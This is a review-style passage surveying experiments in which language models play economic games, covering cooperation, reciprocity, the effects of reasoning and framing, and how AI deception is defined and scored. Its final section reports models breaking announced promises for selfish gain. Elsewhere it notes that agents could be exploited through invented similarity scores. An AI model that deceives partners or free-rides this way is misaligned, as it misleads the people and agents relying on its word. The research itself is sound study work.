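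Earlier experiments had found that people often end up taking turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a script that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. The two made the same choice in five of the ten rounds, which gave GPT-4 50 points and the script 35. If GPT-4 had followed the alternating pattern, each would have scored 85. Its unforgiving play in the Prisoner's Dilemma had at least benefited its own score, but here its strategy reduced it. The result didn't change when the experimenters relabelled the options, reordered them or altered the cover story.

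However, the script never gives in. Holding out against a partner who gives in earns 100. People don't always find the alternating pattern either. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone with a related game. Some pairs alternated almost perfectly, and more did so when they could watch each other's moves develop.

### Asking for a prediction first

GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but stubbornly didn't act on its predictions. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, or from the third when it watched the same game as an outsider.

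When GPT-4 was prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a technique called social chain-of-thought prompting, it began taking turns in the fifth round.

The prompt suits this game because the best response to a predicted move is to match it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more in the current round whatever the other player is predicted to do. Kang (2026) proved a more general result in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Under certain assumptions, agents that only predict the next move and respond to it end up close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. They have to plan further ahead to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

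Akata and colleagues also tested the prompt on 195 people recruited online, who played ten rounds of each game. They were told that their partner might be a person or a machine, but it was always GPT-4, with or without the prompt. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the version prompted to predict first, and they earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, which one would not expect from Kang's argument, and people's scores did not clearly change. Participants were also more likely to think the predicting version was human.

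This experiment shows that the prompt made GPT-4 a better partner, but not how GPT-4 compares with a human partner, because nobody in it played with another person.

### What newer models do

The unforgiving behaviour seen in GPT-4, which came out in 2023, also appears in newer models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, on 38 games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84% and 0.3%. Some of the partners were scripts that always defect, and forgiving those would be a mistake, so these rates don't show how the models would treat a partner who defected only once.

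The models' overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso places people near the middle, citing an average of 37% in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. But most of the models' games lasted ten rounds, which gives players more reason to cooperate. The final round allows a closer comparison. People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time when they know it is the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. The strongest models played each match-up only once, so small differences between them mean little.

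Some newer models still do worse when players' preferences conflict. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna played against copies of itself, with a score of 1 representing the best joint outcome. It scored between 0.86 and 1 in four kinds of game, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and Battle of the Sexes.

### A Turing test for choices

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it can't tell it from a person. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to games in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. Their preprint, *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), compares two versions of ChatGPT with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the games on a teaching platform.

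The procedure draws one choice at random from the chatbot and one from the people, then asks which of the two is more common among people. In the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 45.1% of people cooperated and 54.9% defected, so defecting counts as the more human choice. The GPT-4 version of ChatGPT cooperated 91.7% of the time. The possible results are

- the chatbot looks more human (it defects and the person cooperates): 0.083 × 0.451 = 3.8%
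- the person looks more human (the chatbot cooperates and the person defects): 0.917 × 0.549 = 50.3%
- a tie (both make the same choice): the remaining 45.9%

If a second random person took the chatbot's place, each person would look more human than the other 24.8% of the time. ChatGPT failed badly in this game because it cooperated too much. But averaged over all the games, it passed, looking more human than the person in 45.2% of pairings and less human in 31.3%.

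A machine can do better than people on this test because the test favours typical choices. A program that always defected would win 45.1% of the time and tie the rest, although no human population behaves that way. Mei and colleagues themselves note that someone who knew the program's habits could easily pick it out.

They also looked for the goal that best explains the choices. They assumed that a player maximises

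$$b \times \text{own payoff} + (1-b) \times \text{partner's payoff},$$

where $b = 1$ is pure selfishness. The best fit was $b = 0.5$ for the chatbots and $b = 0.6$ for people. Compared with people, ChatGPT earned less for itself in every game except the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. It earned more for its partner in all of them. Mei and colleagues suggest that this could suit it to settling disputes or caregiving. Someone who sends it to bargain on their behalf may be less pleased.

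### How choices respond to changes

A more demanding test than matching cooperation rates is to change the game and see whether models respond as people do.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open models with data from an earlier human experiment of 100 rounds. People who kept the same partner cooperated 56.1% of the time. When partners changed between rounds, cooperation fell to 28.5%, as one would expect if people cooperate partly because they will meet again. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions. Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%, while Phi Mini rose from 28% to 50%. The individual figures are uncertain because Gao and Raffo ran no significance tests and the models' "changing partner" was a single model without memory. But none of the five models showed the large drop seen in people.

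*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, each with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, on three kinds of response that help people sustain cooperation. Three were reasoning models, which think at length before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models.

The test of *direct reciprocity*, or treating partners as they treat you, had the models play 30 rounds against generous and extortionate scripted partners. The score was a model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. Reasoning models averaged 0.29, while the others averaged −0.03 because they cooperated about equally with both kinds of partner. The score of one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.53 to 0.80 after a one-sentence reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total.

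For *reputation*, the models played single rounds with strangers whose records they could see. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with well-regarded strangers than with badly regarded ones, compared with 37 points for the other models. When their own choice would go on record, the reasoning models cooperated about 12 points more and the others 4.

To test *group dynamics*, the experimenters had five copies of a model play one another and told some of them to keep cooperating whatever happened. In human experiments, a few people who always cooperate can keep cooperation going in a group. The agents told to cooperate had the same effect on the other agents in groups of reasoning models, but in groups of instruction-tuned models the other agents cooperated less.

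Jung and colleagues criticise the reasoning models for short-sightedness, but on these measures those models look more human than the instruction-tuned ones. It is harder to judge how closely they match people, because the human patterns come from earlier studies and SODE compares mainly the direction of each effect. A model could therefore respond far more weakly or strongly than people do and still appear to match.

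Another test varies the size of the stakes. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) repeats an ultimatum game experiment from villages in Northeast India, using ten language models. The villagers proposed how to split sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages, and they offered a smaller share as the sum grew. The models received the same instructions and also played the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse the offer. A proposer who fears refusal should offer more in the ultimatum game. Five models did so, but the other five offered more in the dictator game.

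| | Average ultimatum offer | As the sum grows | Offers more when refusal is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 19% | Falls | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Moves up and down | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Moves up and down | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Mostly flat | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | Falls | No |

Claude Opus 4.1's average offer almost exactly matches the human average, but it doesn't respond to stakes as people do. Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers change with the stakes in the same direction as people's, but they are tiny and don't account for the risk that the other player will refuse. The 20,000 rupees were hypothetical for the models, which may explain part of the difference.

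### Which people, and why copy them?

The villagers' 19% is itself unusual, since people offer around 40% in most ultimatum experiments. The original experimenters wanted to see how responders treated low offers, so they explained in the instructions that the smallest offer would leave the proposer with the most money. GPT-5.1's 45% looks quite human when compared with the usual 40%, but very generous when compared with 19%.

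Human baselines differ in their samples as well as their instructions. Mei and colleagues' students may not represent other adults, and M3-Bench's human baseline is 50 people from an online recruitment site. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) notes that play in these games also varies between cultures. A claim that a model is "human-like" therefore needs to specify which people it was compared with and which instructions were used.

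Human play is often not worth copying. In the experiment that Gao and Raffo used, people with a fixed partner averaged 212 points, but would have earned 300 by always cooperating with each other. Qwen did earn 300, but only because its partner also cooperated, and a defector could have left it with nothing. *Learning to Play* (2026) makes the general objection to Turing's test that some human behaviour is unintelligent and some intelligent behaviour is not human. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites recent findings that more capable models move towards Nash equilibrium and away from human choices, so they would score worse if skill were measured by resemblance to people.

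The argument that agents will live among people is a good reason to test whether they understand people, but they can do that without acting like them. An agent playing Battle of the Sexes needs to know that its partner may expect to take turns, but it doesn't need to lose its temper as often as its partner does. Crandall and colleagues' algorithm S# cooperated well with people even though it kept its promises more reliably than they did. Acting like people matters more when researchers want models to stand in for human participants, which is the purpose of several of these studies.

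### Similar choices from a different process

A model that stands in for people also has to reproduce the variety among them. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT's choices were much more tightly clustered than people's. The comparison is partly unfair because it sets one chatbot, asked 30 times, against thousands of individuals, and one person asked 30 times might be just as consistent. The narrow range still matters, though, because a single model may deal with millions of people, all of whom will be exposed to any bad tendency it has.

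Prompts can restore some of the variety. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, gave a model a profile such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and searched for the profiles that best reproduced 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people. Profiles with just three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) closely matched the decisions across ten roles in classic games. Profiles fitted to a person's choices in some games also predicted that person's choices in another game fairly well.

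Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not establish that the model captures people's motives or reasoning. The researchers did the searching, and they already had the human answers. The same caution applies to conversation. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) found that people judged each of three AI systems to be the human at least half the time, but only when the systems had suitable prompts. If a line in the prompt can make the same model act selfish or trusting, its resemblance to people in one test is weak evidence of how it will behave under another prompt.

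## Whether cooperation responds to incentives or is a habit

A high cooperation rate can come from good judgement, a trained habit or a cue in the prompt, such as the word "partner". Likewise, a model that never cooperates could be selfish, or it could be correctly following an instruction to earn as many points as possible.

An agent that gives from habit will keep giving when it has nothing left to gain, and an agent that reacts to a cue may stop when someone rewords the prompt. Researchers can therefore test whether cooperation responds to incentives by changing the incentives and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

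### A game with a disaster in it

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that researchers devised to study climate action. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, with no refunds, and then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$.

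A fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. Suppose the other five players give their fair shares. If the sixth player also gives 20, they keep the remaining 20 for certain. If they give nothing, the group misses the target, and they keep their 40 units only if the disaster doesn't happen. With a disaster probability of $p$, that is worth $40(1-p)$ on average, which is 36 units at $p = 0.1$ and 4 units at $p = 0.9$. The two choices are equal when $40(1-p) = 20$, so giving 20 is the better choice when $p$ is above $1/2$.

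The better choice for the group also switches at one half. Below that, six players who all give nothing are better off on average than six who all give their share. Above it, everyone giving a fair share is a Nash equilibrium, but so is everyone giving nothing, because one player can't reach the target alone with 40 units.

Contributing is a dominated action when there is no risk, and also once the outcome is settled because the pool has either reached 120 or fallen too far behind to catch up. Neither kindness nor caution can justify giving in these cases, since the units help nobody. Caution could explain giving at low risk, though, because a player who dreads ending up with nothing may prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40.

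| | Habit of giving a fair share | Very cautious player | Player maximising average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, others give 20 each | Gives 20 | Gives 20 | Gives 0 |
| 90% risk, others give 20 each | Gives 20 | Gives 20 | Gives 20 |
| No risk | Gives 20 | Gives 0 | Gives 0 |
| Outcome already settled | Keeps giving | Stops | Stops |

### What five models gave

Huynh and colleagues chose five models, each from a different company and of the kind a business might use to run many agents. Six copies of the same model played together, in ten games at each of 11 levels of risk. The table gives the average contribution per player, out of 40.

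| | No risk | 10% | 50% | 90% | Games reaching the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% | 5.0 |

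Every model except Grok gave about the fair share at every positive level of risk, and every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also gave when there was no risk. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok's groups reached it in about the seventh round, and each player then wasted another 13 units. Qwen gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then, 95% of the time, gave nothing in the tenth. Its groups usually had 108 units before the last round and would have succeeded if each player had given 2 more. Qwen gave nothing in the last round as often when the group needed the units as when it didn't, so it seems to have been reacting to the round number.

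### What the prompt left out

In the original prompt, Huynh and colleagues called the pool a "climate account", wrote that the group "must" reach its target, and said twice that this meant 2 units per round. They did not state the player's goal. A model could reasonably have treated reaching the target as its task, even when there was no disaster to prevent.

They therefore rewrote the prompt in neutral language. In another version, they added that the only thing that mattered to the player was its own final cash payoff.

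| | Original prompt, no risk | Neutral wording, no risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% | Own payoff only, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

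The moral tone of the original wording made little difference, but stating the goal nearly eliminated giving at zero risk for Claude and Gemini. Much of that giving was therefore a default that one sentence could turn off, which is a milder fault than failing to understand the game. When there was a risk, Claude and Gemini still gave the same amount whether it was 10% or 90%, which extreme caution could explain. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little to giving its full share as the risk rose.

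The hints about 2 units per round were not the cause either. When Huynh and colleagues deleted them, no model gave significantly less, and Qwen's average contribution nearly doubled. They tried only one phrasing of the sentence about payoffs and did not test a sentence telling players to care about the group, so the drop could come partly from having any clear goal, selfish or not.

The models' answers to direct questions make ignorance a less likely explanation for their flat contributions. In separate calls, the experimenters asked whether giving 2 every round and reaching the target pays more on average than giving nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. Their answers switched with the risk, but their contributions in the same games hardly changed. GPT-4 had similarly predicted its partner's moves in Battle of the Sexes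 without acting on the predictions. But the experimenters' question spelled out the two outcomes to compare, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model could have found the best move unaided.

### Playing beside scripted partners

If cooperation is a fixed default, it also should not depend on what the other players do. To test this, Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted players that always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group.

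Giving nothing is the best response both to partners who always give 4, because they reach the target on their own, and to partners who always give 0, because the target is then out of reach. Yet the models gave something in all 500 games with such partners. This is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because the models didn't know that their partners were scripts and could sensibly give something in the early rounds to see what happened. That reason doesn't apply to units given after the outcome was settled. GPT-5.6 Luna gave none of these, and Claude and Gemini averaged about 1 unit or less. Qwen gave 12 with partners who always gave 0 and 8 with partners who always gave 4, while Grok gave 11 and 16. The prompt listed every past contribution without adding them up, so poor arithmetic may explain some of this late giving.

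"Habit" is a fair description of Grok but only half right for most of the other models, which adjusted to other players but mostly ignored the stakes. Claude gave about 21 units beside fair-share partners, 15 beside partners who always gave 4, and 8 beside partners who gave nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 20, 4.5 and 8.5 respectively. For every model but Grok, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions across the three scripts that give a fixed amount, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player who always gave the best response.

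### Which habits survive selection

Two players in the same group share the same outcome, so the one who gives less has the higher expected payoff unless disaster is certain. Whether this makes stinginess spread depends on whom the players compare themselves with.

When one Qwen player joins five Gemini players at 90% risk, Qwen often skips its last payment, and the group often fails. Qwen's expected payoff averages 9.5 units and Gemini's 9.2. If these six are the whole population and players copy whoever earns more, Qwen has the advantage. The result changes if the same Qwen player is in a population with 29 Gemini players and groups of six are formed at random. Each Gemini player then has only a 5 in 29 chance of sharing a group with Qwen, and otherwise earns 20 units. Gemini's average is therefore about 18 units, roughly twice Qwen's.

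In Huynh and colleagues' simulations, selection in a population of six favoured Qwen at every risk level tested. At 90% risk, the selected populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30, Gemini took over at 50% and 90% risk and always reached the target, while Qwen still won at 10%. Tewolde and colleagues found that selection raises cooperation, but their simulations did not include this small-group effect. A company that ranks the agents on one team against each other and replaces the lowest earners could therefore reduce cooperation. The winners also depended on which models were available, and all of these payoffs came from the original prompt, which did not state a goal.

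### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Several experiments from 2025 pointed to extended reasoning as a cause of low cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) borrowed its title from a human study in which people who decided faster gave more, though psychologists still debate how to interpret that finding. The paper's main experiment was a one-shot public goods game with four players. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back 50 from that contribution.

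GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado had it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again lowered the rate by 58%. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, and the table shows how many times out of 100 each cooperated.

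| Without → with extended reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model, extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

In every family, models cooperated less with reasoning, but reasoning alone can't explain how much a model cooperates, since DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated without it and Claude kept cooperating with it. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it changes a setting on one model, while the other pairs may also differ in training.

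The prompts did not state a goal, but in one trial GPT-4o's written reasoning ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". Reasoning may lower cooperation partly by leading the model to treat an open question as a textbook exercise, with the usual textbook goal of self-interest.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 players earned less. Both models adjusted to their partners. GPT-4o gave less over time when playing with o1, and o1 gave more when playing with GPT-4o.

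*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, each receiving 20 tokens per round. Before each round, every player joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the receiver 1, while a punishment cost the giver 1 token and took 3 from the receiver. Again, the players had no stated goal.

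| | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment with similar rules gave 18.3 tokens. All four ordinary models gave more than any of the reasoning models. But o3-mini, the one model tested at several levels of reasoning, gave more as it reasoned more. The high setting had only one run, so this trend is uncertain, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning itself caused free-riding.

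The reasoning models also failed in different ways. o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero, and its explanations described free-riding as the best strategy. At low and medium settings, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened, which looks more like a habit than greed. Contributions from o1-preview, and from o3-mini at its high setting, swung back and forth. Every model, including the cooperative ones, rewarded more often than it punished, which is the reverse of what people did.

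In CoopEval's later baseline, Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning. They suggest that companies may now train all their models on written reasoning, so switching it off no longer gives a clean comparison. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time for Li and Shirado but only about half the time in CoopEval, probably in part because CoopEval's prompts told it to maximise its own points.

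In the SODE tests, reasoning models were better than ordinary models at telling generous partners from exploitative ones. The evidence as a whole supports only the claim that many models from 2024 and 2025 reduced their unconditional giving when they reasoned more. It doesn't establish that reasoning makes models worse at cooperating when it is advantageous.

### The same payoffs in different words

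*Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) describes an experiment in which people cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma when the experimenters called it the "Community game" than when they called it the "Wall Street game". An agent that cares only about payoffs should play the same way whatever the game is called.

Models also respond to the story in which a game is framed. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a story about friends sharing raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points over a business story with identical payoffs. The paper reconstructed this estimate from published cooperation rates for three models and four games, without running new games. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that when older models were given a prompt about talk within a team, their defection rates did not differ significantly between games, so the story seems to have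 mattered more than the payoffs.

In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models read realistic scenarios with the structure of a game, and adding the numerical payoffs pushed them towards self-interested play. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs and no story, the vast majority of models chose the Nash equilibrium. A benchmark that shows only a payoff table may therefore underestimate how often the same model would cooperate in a situation described in ordinary words.

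Emotion, language and persona also affect how agents play. *Framing the Game* (2025) cites work in which GPT-4 played more rationally than GPT-3.5 except when the prompt expressed anger. Huynh and colleagues cite FAIRGAME, a system for running agents through standard games, in which results depended on the language of the prompt and the personality assigned to the agent. Their own game was in English and without personas, so the fair-share default may not hold in other languages or for agents with personas.

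Responding to a label can be reasonable. In a stag hunt, a friendly label may give a player reason to expect the other to hunt stag, and the player's best move depends on that expectation. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the label gives a player who wants only points no reason to change its move, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

### Cooperating with a lookalike

That argument assumes that the two players choose independently, which may be wrong when both are copies of one model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

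Suppose both players would normally defect and get 1 point each, but one considers cooperating instead. It believes that with probability $b$ its partner will reason the same way and switch too. If the partner switches, each gets 2 points, and if not, the lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore earns $2b$ points on average, which is more than the 1 point from defecting when $b$ is above one half.

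Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under *evidential* decision theory, because a player's own choice is evidence of what a similar player will choose, but not under *causal* decision theory, because the choice has no effect on the partner.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often giving causal reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was highest, at 70%, when the score was 80%, but it never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Each figure comes from only ten samples.

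In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the way to get the most points for themselves and rarely mentioned the common good. Their choices also shifted in the expected direction when Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs. Both findings suggest that the models' cooperation responds to incentives.

Other results look more like a response to a cue. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude also cooperated when told that the score came from coin tosses or die rolls, which do not predict how a partner will play. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly disregarded such scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Some models cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities. Anyone able to invent a high similarity score could exploit such agents.

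### Is one-shot defection a failure?

Li and Shirado define social intelligence as making decisions that optimise outcomes through interaction with others. By that definition, their groups of reasoning models did poorly, because they missed most of the gains available to them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that cooperation may need targeted training, since it does not come automatically with greater ability. They worry about agents that will share work and resources with others, because few users would want such an agent to take everything it can get away with.

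Tewolde and colleagues treat defection as the rational choice and see changing the rules of the game as the remedy. They note that a Prisoner's Dilemma is a dilemma only if the points capture everything the players care about.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the prompts. Tewolde and colleagues gave the models a goal under which defecting against an unrelated stranger is correct. The two 2025 studies stated no goal, so their results show which goal a model assumes by default. Calling that default a failure requires a judgment about what users would have wanted, which can't be derived from a payoff table. When a model plays a near-copy of itself, the correct choice is harder to determine because it depends on an unsettled question in decision theory.

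### Tests that can tell the explanations apart

Varying the stakes can show whether cooperation responds to incentives only if the variation changes which action is best. Tewolde and colleagues repeated their Prisoner's Dilemma with continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and cooperation between fixed partners barely changed. All three probabilities are above one half, the threshold for their payoffs, so a calculating agent and a habitual cooperator could both have produced this result. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 would have distinguished the two. The reputation version was more informative because cooperation rose slightly as future rounds became less likely, the opposite of how an agent responding to incentives would behave.

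Dominated actions allow a cleaner test because no belief about the other players or attitude to risk can justify them. The test works only if the prompt states the goal, as the collapse of zero-risk giving in Huynh and colleagues' game shows. With fixed partners, the tester can calculate the best response exactly but must give the agent some rounds to learn what its partners are doing.

All three designs also need repeated runs and reworded prompts. In Huynh and colleagues' main experiment, Grok 4.20 gave 6 units more at 90% risk than at 10%, which looked like a response to the stakes. When they ran the same prompt again, the difference was less than 2 units.

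## What counts as deception and how it is scored

It is harder to tell whether an agent has deceived someone than whether it cooperates for the reward or out of habit. Changing the stakes can show why an agent cooperates, but deception usually depends on what the agent believed and what it wanted the other player to believe. Researchers also define deception differently, so two studies can report very different rates for the same behaviour.

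### One promise, four definitions

*Lying* is the narrowest of the usual definitions of deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard philosophical account, in which lying is making a false statement without believing it. Many game experiments count *broken promises* instead, because a program can detect them by comparing what an agent announced with what it did.

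In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a definition based on causal models of games. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it, one agent deceives another about a claim if

1. the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision,
2. the second agent believes the claim, and the claim is false, and
3. the first agent does not believe the claim.

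This definition covers true statements and silence as well as lies. Under its test of intent, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as content to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed either way. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves out intent and counts a system as deceptive when the system's signals lead someone to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system.

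Suppose Ana and Ben are playing the three-player public goods game, where each point in the pot returns half a point to every player. Ana wants Ben to contribute. In each case below, she ends up keeping her own point.

| What happens | Lie | Broken promise | Ward's definition | Effect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says she will contribute but plans not to. Ben believes her and contributes. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
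| Ana says the same, with the same plan, but Ben doesn't believe her. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ana says she will contribute and means it. Ben believes her and contributes, but she then changes her mind. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana says truthfully that she contributed last time, so that Ben will expect it again. He does, and contributes. | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree only on the first case. The last case counts under Ward's test because Ana would have had no reason to mention the previous round if Ben had been certain to contribute anyway. Some researchers would also count the second case as deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a psychological definition under which a deliberate attempt is enough, "whether successful or not".

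A promise can also fail because the agent was never able to keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their tools don't allow. For example, an assistant that cannot send messages might promise a reminder without intending to mislead anyone.

To score false beliefs directly, a tester has to know what the listener believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called belief misalignment, which compares the listener's beliefs after the speaker's messages with the truth about each relevant feature. If a car buyer ends up wrong about the mileage but right about the age, only the mileage adds to the score. The measure catches true but misleading statements that a fact-checker would pass, but by itself it doesn't distinguish deception from an honest mistake.

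### Announce first, then choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, broke promises in six one-shot games with three to five players. The prompt explains the rules, includes an instruction to maximise the model's payout, and states what the model and the other players have publicly announced. The model then chooses its move in private, and the researchers count the move as a lie if it differs from the model's announcement.

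They sort these deviations by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the model had kept its word. The comparison assumes that everyone else does what they announced.

| Type of deviation | Deviator's payoff | Group's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Stays the same or rises |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls |
| Altruistic | Stays the same or falls | Rises |
| Sabotaging | Stays the same or falls | Stays the same or falls |

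Suppose all three players in the public goods game announce that they will contribute their point. If they all do, each gets 1.5 points. If one player keeps the point instead, that player gets 2. This deviation is selfish because it raises the player's own payoff by 0.5 while lowering the group total from 4.5 to 4. The experiment used the same multiplier but gave each player 5 tokens, so a player who withheld all 5 while the others contributed everything would gain 2.5 and lower the total from 22.5 to 20.

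Other broken promises help everyone. In the fishing game, each of three players catches up to 5 fish, and if the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. In one scenario, the model has announced a catch of 2 and the other two players have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, the total is 10 and nobody gets any fish. If the model catches 1 instead, it gets 1 fish and the others get 4 each. Few people would blame the model for this "win-win deviation", but it still adds to the lying rate.

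### Why the rates depend on opportunity

The rules of a game limit which types of deviation are possible. In the public goods game, every profitable deviation harms the group. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, at least one player must accept a loss to prevent a larger one, and no deviation can be selfish. A model might therefore look selfish only because the test contained many public goods games.

To correct for this, Shi and colleagues divide the number of deviations of each type by the number of scenarios that allowed that type. Suppose a model makes 10 selfish deviations in 100 scenarios, only 20 of which allowed one. Its raw rate is 10%, but its corrected rate is 50%.

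On this measure, the models made win-win deviations 72.9% of the time, selfish ones 38.4%, altruistic ones 27.7% and sabotaging ones 19.3%. Most models were more likely to break a promise when doing so would harm no one.

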